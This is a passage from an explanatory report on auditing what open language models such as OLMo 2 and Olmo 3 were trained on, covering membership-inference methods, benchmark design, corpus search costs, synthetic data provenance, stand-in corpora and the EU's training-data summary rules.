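| Academic papers (peS2o) | Pre-training | 0.50 |
| Preference data | Post-training (DPO) | 0.50 |

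Without the three curated maths sets, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring stages shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06. Forum posts and web pages about mathematics score about the same as other text, so mathematical text isn't easy to detect in general.

Shi and colleagues argue that repetition doesn't explain the pattern, because the web pages occurred nine times on average and the MATH prompts only 1.5 times. But their figure for the GSM8K prompts, 1.25, matches the average number of RLVR passes over GSM8K in the four models (1, 1, 2 and 1). It apparently excludes the copies of the same problems in the mid-training data, which average six. RLVR doesn't train a model to predict its prompts, so those earlier copies more likely explain why the prompts are so easy to detect.

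Repetition also makes it harder to compare model sizes. Averaged over the better methods that need no labelled examples, AUC rose from 0.61 for the 1B model to 0.68 for 13B, then only to 0.69 for 32B. Shi and colleagues suggest that scale alone may not keep making detection easier. However, the larger models were also trained on the tested mid-training sources more times, counting all the runs that Ai2 averaged.

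| Model | Copies of each tested mid-training text | Zlib AUC, mid-training | Zlib AUC, pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 7B | 3 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 13B | 10 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 32B | 10 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The mid-training AUC levels off at the same point as the number of copies, and the pre-training AUC barely rises. For GSM8K, the zlib ratio already reaches an AUC of 0.99 with the 32B model, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The plateau may therefore have little to do with model size.

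The five best methods gave similar results on other models. Olmo 3 was also trained on GSM8K problems in mid-training, and the methods' average AUC on these problems was 0.97 for the 7B model and 0.99 for the 32B. On web text, the AUCs for two models from the DCLM project and for SmolLM2-1.7B were within 0.04 of those for OLMo 2 models of similar size.

### When the groups don't match

To measure how much the matching matters, Shi and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark for seven of the nine kinds of data. They kept the non-members but drew the members at random, matching only the number of texts and tokens. Every method's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven.

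The changes went in both directions. On web pages about mathematics, the random members were on average eight years older than the non-members. This raised the AUC of the loss by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib ratio by 0.31. The largest change, 0.42, was also on these pages, for a method that refines ReCaLL's choice of prefix. An investigator therefore can't correct a high AUC from badly matched texts by subtracting a standard amount, and a low AUC from such texts may hide a real signal.

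### Are the benchmark's texts typical?

The texts Ai2 rejected are of lower quality than those it used, so Shi and colleagues matched the two groups by boundary sampling. They took non-members that had only just failed Ai2's quality filter and members that had only just passed it. The two groups resemble each other, but the drawback is that the members differ a lot from typical training text. Matching the academic papers by date had a similar effect.

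| Property | Members in the benchmark | Randomly drawn members |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score of web pages | 0.018 | 0.131 |
| Share of a code file taken up by its most frequent word | about 29% | 9% |
| Votes for a Stack Exchange question | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Average date of academic papers | December 2022 | February 2014 |

The code results thus come from unusually repetitive files, and the AUC of 0.50 for academic papers comes from papers from a few weeks around December 2022. These results provide little evidence about ordinary code or older papers.

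The filter raises a different problem. It removes non-members that share many 13-token runs with the corpus, such as pages full of standard legal notices, but members with the same notices can stay. The model would predict those members well even if it had never trained on them, so the AUC could be too high. This is most likely for the web pages, because each member occurs nine times on average. The bag-of-words check might not detect the bias, since it ignores word order. Academic papers and preference data score only 0.50, so the bias can't be large everywhere.

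An auditor could fix the imbalance by applying the same limit to members, counting only runs that also occur in other documents. The auditor could also score the texts with a model that trained on neither group, which should give an AUC of 0.5. Pythia could serve for GSM8K, because Pythia's corpus dates from 2020 and GSM8K from 2021. Testing more models that trained on the members, as Shi and colleagues did, can't reveal the bias, because the same texts would be easy for all of them to predict.

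The filter is unlikely to explain the result for GSM8K, because at least 1,040 of the 1,119 candidate non-members passed it. These candidates were the 1,319 problems in the test set, minus 200 that Ai2 had used during development. No held-out text from arXiv or from the collection of mathematical proofs and code passed the filter, so the benchmark covers neither. The supposedly held-out arXiv papers may have entered the corpus through another source.

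### Training many reference models

All these scores use only the model being tested. Stronger methods also train reference models to measure how a text's loss changes when a model trains on it. LiRA is one of the strongest of these methods. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, to measure how well it works for language models.

For each test, they took a pool of web texts and trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of it. About 64 of the models had therefore trained on any given text and about 64 had not. LiRA fits a normal distribution to the text's losses in each group and compares how well the two fit its loss in the target model:

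Λ(x) = p_in(loss of the target on x) / p_out(loss of the target on x)

Suppose a text's loss averages 2.90 in the models that trained on it and 3.00 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.92, the likelihood ratio is e^(−0.08) / e^(−1.28) ≈ 3.3, so this loss is about three times as likely if the target trained on the text than if it didn't.

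Even this method reached an AUC of at most 0.699 when the target model was trained on its data once, with about 20 training tokens per weight. That result was for a model with 85 million weights, and the AUC for the largest model was only 0.553. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling their number from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by 0.2 per cent.

Repetition helped much more. For a model with 140 million weights, ten passes through 7 million texts raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. With only about 524,000 texts, it was 0.864 after two passes and close to 1 after 13. This fits the high scores for the repeated GSM8K problems in OLMo 2.

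Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what weaker methods could achieve in this setting. The bound doesn't apply directly to OLMo 2. The KTH researchers reached 0.767 with a single twin model for documents inserted once during mid-training. But OLMo 2 1B trained on about 200 times as many tokens as the largest model in the LiRA study, which may make any one pre-training text harder to detect.

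Averages also hide how unreliable individual verdicts are. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the published version of the study, reports that chance differences between training runs make many verdicts statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for the 140-million-weight model, 713 were members. Half of the pool were members. If only 1 per cent had been, about one in every 41 texts flagged at the same threshold would have been a member.

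None of the 713 members was practical to extract. Even for the easiest one, the model would have needed about 230,000 attempts, each starting from the first 50 tokens, to have a 90 per cent chance of reproducing the next 50.

Few outsiders could use LiRA on a closed model. They would need to know its design and training recipe, have similar training data, and pay for about 128 training runs of the same size. An auditor can then use the same reference models to test every text in the pool, but a text outside the pool has no "in" group of models that trained on it. To test such a text, the auditor has to train more models or use a weaker version of the test that relies only on models that never trained on it.

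## What limits an audit when the corpus is huge or only partly disclosed?

An open corpus lets an auditor avoid the uncertainty of membership inference only if the auditor has the resources to search all of it and the released files are the ones the model was trained on.

### The cost of searching everything

Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 CPU hours to index Dolma 3, the pre-training corpus of Olmo 3. That would take about six weeks on one server with 64 processor cores. The index fills 52 terabytes. At seven bytes per token, that is about 7.4 trillion Llama 2 tokens, or 6 trillion by Ai2's count. The index only has to be built once, and later searches take little compute.

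Embedding search needs graphics processors. Spiesberger and colleagues' partial search of Olmo 3's data covered 260 gigabytes and took about 384 chip-hours (two days on eight H100 chips). It included 1 per cent of the pre-training data, so embedding everything would take at most 100 times as many chip-hours, or 38,400. Ettinger and colleagues price a chip-hour at two dollars and put the cost of training Olmo 3 32B at $2.75 million. At that hourly price, the partial search cost under $800 and a full one would cost up to about $77,000. A developer could therefore embed its whole corpus for a few per cent of its training budget, but many university groups could not afford to.

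### What a 1 per cent sample misses

If a text occurs k times in the corpus, each time in a separate document, and the auditor searches a random share s of the documents, then

chance of finding at least one copy = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Copies in the corpus | Chance that a 1 per cent sample contains one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 7 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

For Olmo 3, Ai2 repeated the best web pages in the pre-training mix up to seven times. Even a page repeated seven times would most likely be missing from the sample.

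If a search finds no copies of a text, it therefore shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the text occurs fewer than about 300 times in the whole corpus. If it finds one copy, the best estimate is 100 copies in total, but anything from 3 to about 550 is compatible with the result.

Samples are more useful for judging whether a whole collection leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing resembling the 250 murder mysteries of the MuSR benchmark in the sample or the post-training data. If each mystery had occurred once in the pre-training data, in its own document, the sample would have had a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one. But if one file had held all 250, the chance would have been 1 per cent. Leaks can take this second form, since Ai2 found entire test sets in its mid-training sources.

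### Why a full index still gives only a lower bound

An exact search of a full index gives the correct count for a string, with no sampling error, but that count is only a minimum for the number of copies a human reader would recognise.

Differences in tokenisation can hide copies. Barmina and colleagues therefore searched the training data for each test sentence using both possible tokenisations of its first word, and compared the sentence as plain text with every document retrieved. They then removed the test sentences that occurred in the training data.

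Developers also change text before training on it, and several of Ai2's changes would break a match:

- Some of the older data contain placeholders instead of phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses. A search for a sentence with the original address finds nothing.
- In one code collection used for Olmo 3's mid-training, Ai2 split half of the documents into a beginning, a middle and an end, so that the model would learn to fill gaps. A string that crosses one of the cuts no longer matches.
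- Ai2 added SFT conversations to the same mid-training mix, but with blank lines in place of the chat template. An auditor who searches for a conversation with its template misses this copy.

Ai2 made the last change because, in a trial, a model trained on the template's special tokens during mid-training began to output them in its answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 per cent to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer parse the answers.

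Paraphrasing makes source text even harder to find. For Olmo 3's mid-training, Ai2 used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 billion tokens. A search of this dataset for an original comment may find nothing, even though the model trained on what the comment said.

An index may also leave out a training stage. Barmina and colleagues say their index covers Olmo 3's pre-training data, about 6 trillion tokens, but the base model they tested had also gone through mid-training and long-document training. If the index omits those stages, the search would miss anything the model copied only from them, and their figures for Olmo 3 would be slightly too low.

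### Data that changed after release

Ai2 has corrected Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, so a search of the current file should no longer find the ZebraLogic test puzzles that the original model trained on. A search would also miss training documents that a developer had withdrawn after a copyright or privacy complaint.

If the developer only removed text, any match in the new version was also in the original. A missing match is evidence only about the new version. If the developer also added or replaced text, a match does not prove that the older model was trained on that text.

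If developers remove documents from a published corpus, they can still let auditors check for them by publishing a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice no two texts share one. Anyone who already has a removed document could then confirm that it was in the training data, without the developer republishing it. This works only for exact copies, since changing one comma changes the hash.

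### Text written by other companies' models

Both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 learned from text that other companies' models wrote. Walsh and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues name these models, among others:

| Trained model | Stage | Text | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Mid-training | Maths problems with solutions, 0.23B tokens | GPT-4o |
| OLMo 2 | Mid-training | Conversational versions of maths problems, 6.48B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
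| OLMo 2 | DPO | Preferred and rejected answers | 20 models of various families |
| Olmo 3 | Mid-training | Questions based on Reddit, 5.9B | GPT-4o mini |
| Olmo 3 | Mid-training | Questions about Wikipedia passages, 3.0B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
| Olmo 3 | Mid-training | Rewritten web pages on maths, 7.35B | Qwen 3 |
| Olmo 3 | Mid-training | Worked reasoning on maths, code and puzzles, 1.0B | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
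| Olmo 3 Think | SFT | Reasoning and answers | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO | Preferred answers | Qwen 3 32B |
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO | Rejected answers | Qwen 3 0.6B |

About 58 per cent of Olmo 3's mid-training mix is from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, though some of these, such as FLAN, come largely from templates rather than from a language model.

Ai2 released the synthetic text that GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 generated for OLMo 2's training, so an auditor can search it like any other text in the corpus. But the companies behind those two models haven't released their training data. Suppose GPT-4o had memorised a competition problem and repeated it when Ai2 asked for a new one. If it repeated the problem word for word, an exact search would find it and prove that OLMo 2 trained on it. If GPT-4o changed the names and numbers, the corpus would contain a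 semantic duplicate with no trace of where it came from. Qwen 2.5 poses the same risk, since it can complete many well-known maths problems from memory.

The auditor can still establish which words OLMo 2 trained on. But the absence of a book or benchmark from the corpus doesn't prove that it had no influence on OLMo 2, because its content could have arrived through another model.

### Public fine-tuning data on an undisclosed base

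Many researchers fine-tune an open-weight model on a public dataset, so outsiders know what data the last stage of training used but not what the earlier stages used. When Ettinger and colleagues wrote their report, all the leading open work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) started from models whose earlier data were undisclosed. They warn that test questions in those data can make random rewards seem as effective as correct ones.

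Because the base model's weights are available, an auditor can still measure what the last stage added by splitting the public dataset into random halves and fine-tuning on one of them, as suggested earlier for OLMo 2's SFT data. Because the split is random, it is independent of what the base model had already learned. A larger gain on the trained half must therefore come from fine-tuning on those examples.

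The experiment doesn't show that the model was first trained on the examples during fine-tuning. Only a search of the undisclosed data could establish that.

### Stand-in corpora

When a model's training corpus is unavailable, researchers sometimes search another corpus instead. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a way to suppress passages that models reproduce. For the first OLMo 7B, they took the passages from its training data. For Llama 2 7B, whose training data are unpublished, they used SlimPajama, a public corpus. They gave the model the text before each passage and kept the passage if the model's next 20 tokens were close to the original. As they acknowledge, this shows that Llama 2 reproduces the passages but not that they were in its training data.

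An audit of a closed model can use a copy of much of the web in place of the training data. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) collected answers to ordinary prompts and, as Barmina and colleagues point out, compared them with a web snapshot. One match for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is "as the sun dipped below the horizon, painting th", cut off mid-word. So many people have written some version of this sentence that a model could produce it without having memorised any particular page.

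The size of a stand-in also matters. Suppose a hidden corpus has 10 trillion tokens and the stand-in has 1 trillion, of which 60 per cent are also in the hidden corpus. A random passage from the stand-in has a 60 per cent chance of being training text, even before the auditor tests the model. But the stand-in covers only 6 per cent of the hidden corpus (0.6 trillion of 10 trillion tokens), so a search of it would miss 94 per cent of the text the model trained on.

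A match in a corpus that stands in for undisclosed training data can suggest that the model was trained on the passage, especially if the passage is long and distinctive and the model gives it a much higher probability than matched controls. The absence of a match does not rule out exposure. The case for exposure is stronger when the developer is known to have used the stand-in corpus, as with Books3 in the tests of novels on Llama 3.1.

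An auditor should use a web snapshot taken before the model's training data cutoff. Pages published after the model's release may contain text that the model generated, so a match could be the model's own output rather than text it memorised.

Researchers could measure how misleading stand-in corpora are by treating OLMo 2 as if its training data were closed. They would search SlimPajama for the model's outputs, judge which ones it had probably memorised, and then check those judgements against the real training corpus.

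### What the EU requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain for all stages of training, from pre-training to post-training.

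| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider collected | Crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content |
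| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Text written by AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market |

Smaller companies need to list only the top 5 per cent of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle box would cover both OLMo 2's corpus and one a thousandth of its size.

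A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind used in training. For OLMo 2's pre-training corpus of 3.90 trillion tokens, the limit would be 117 billion tokens, which only the DCLM web pages exceed. Ai2 could comply without naming the sources of its code, academic papers or encyclopedia articles, or mentioning that it used GSM8K.

The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025. Models on the EU market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can now evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which supervises the rules for the Commission, sent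 its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office will check whether a summary is adequate but not whether a model trained on a particular work.

These summaries can't support an audit of individual texts. The European Commission deliberately left out the works used and the exact mix of sources. A newspaper that finds its domain on the list learns that the developer used some of its pages, but not which ones or how often. A small publisher whose domain isn't listed can't tell whether its site was used, because the site could be among the 90 per cent of domains that the developer needn't name. The Commission recommends that developers answer enquiries about unlisted domains, but they don't have to.

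The summaries could still help auditors choose better stand-ins. If a developer names a public dataset, anyone can download and index it. A match would not prove that the text was in the training data, because the developer may have used only part of the dataset and is required to describe the selection only in general terms.

### Why developers withhold data, and the replies

Of the reasons for withholding data, competition is probably the hardest to answer. Much of the work in training a model goes into choosing, filtering and mixing data, and a rival could copy a published recipe. The Commission accepted this argument when it excluded the exact mix from the template as commercially sensitive. But *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first OLMo, argues that researchers find it difficult to study how training data shape a model's abilities and limitations without the pre-training data. Ai2 has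 also shown that an open model can perform well. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think 32B performs almost as well as Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. But Ai2 is a non-profit, so its example doesn't show that a company could publish its data without losing business.

Copyright gives developers another reason to withhold a corpus, since publishing it means distributing other people's work. Ai2 released Dolma 3 under an open licence, but as Barmina and colleagues note, the licence covers the collection and not every document in it. Publishing the data also gives rights holders evidence they can use in court. These risks explain the secrecy but hardly justify it, because one stated purpose of the EU summary is to help rights holders enforce their rights.

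A developer can avoid the problem by using only openly licensed text, as Comma's developers did, but the corpus will be smaller. Comma's training set has about 464 billion tokens, less than a twelfth of Olmo 3's pre-training mix, and training passed over it more than four times on average. Such repetition tends to increase memorisation.

The privacy argument is strongest for chatbot conversations and other user data that were never public. It is weaker for web pages that anyone can already read, although a searchable corpus makes it easier to find everything written about a person, including pages they have since had deleted. Barmina and colleagues accept that someone could misuse a tool that traces outputs to training data, but think the gain in accountability matters more.

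As a compromise, a developer could keep the corpus private but let outsiders query an index that returns only counts. The owner of an article could then check whether its sentences occur in the corpus without the developer publishing the text or the recipe. The developer would have to limit queries, because otherwise somebody could recover a whole document by extending a known phrase one token at a time, trying every possible next token until the count was above zero. Outsiders would also have to trust that the index was complete, unless an independent inspector compared it with the files used in training.

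### Do findings on OLMo apply to larger closed models?

Researchers can run some of the same tests on closed models, but they can't check the results. Marc Marone of Johns Hopkins University describes this problem in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs*. He and his colleagues estimated how up to date a model's knowledge is by measuring how well it predicts successive versions of the same document. Many models had older knowledge than their stated cutoff dates suggest. For OLMo, the researchers could look in the corpus, where they found old versions of pages in recent web crawls, but they had no way to verify their findings for the closed models they tested.

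Rates of memorisation measured on open models are unlikely to hold for closed ones, since rates vary widely even among the open model families that Chen and colleagues compared. The size of the biggest closed models should raise their rate, while a larger corpus may lower it. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the training corpora are or how often texts repeat in them, so outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger.

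Findings about the direction of an effect are safer to apply to closed models. Repeated texts are easier to extract from OLMo, Comma and the models of *Hubble*, which different groups trained on different data. A closed model trained to predict the next token would probably behave the same way. The finding that memorisation depends on when a text appears in training is harder to apply, because the pattern depends on the learning rate, which companies seldom publish.

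Closed models also reach the public only after post-training, and often with further safeguards. Barmina and colleagues caution that their results for base models may not hold after post-training, which could make copying more or less common. Hakimi and colleagues describe systems that block known training strings while a model generates text, but their own method changes a few of the model's weights instead. After they applied it to 634 passages that the first OLMo 7B could reproduce, a set of 21 attempts per passage recovered only 24 per cent of the passages. They don't claim that the edits removed the underlying information.

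A developer could use such methods on any passage that attracts complaints, so an auditor can't conclude that a closed model never memorised a text just because it fails to reproduce it. If the model does reproduce a long, distinctive passage, that is still strong evidence of memorisation, provided that the prompt didn't contain the passage and the model couldn't look it up online.

A test on OLMo 2 only partly shows how well a method for detecting training data will work on other models. Researchers can check which texts were in OLMo 2's training data, so if a method fails there, they have little reason to trust it on a closed model. A method that works on OLMo 2 may still have a different error rate on another model, because the threshold depends on how that model scores texts it hasn't seen. The auditor has to set the threshold again with new controls, and can't get the necessary probabilities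 for many closed models.

A company could test whether OLMo's rates apply to its own model without releasing any text. It would run the 50-token Wikipedia test at the false-positive rates Cooper and colleagues used for OLMo 2, and publish the results. It could then repeat the test on books, code and post-training data, for which outsiders have even less evidence.
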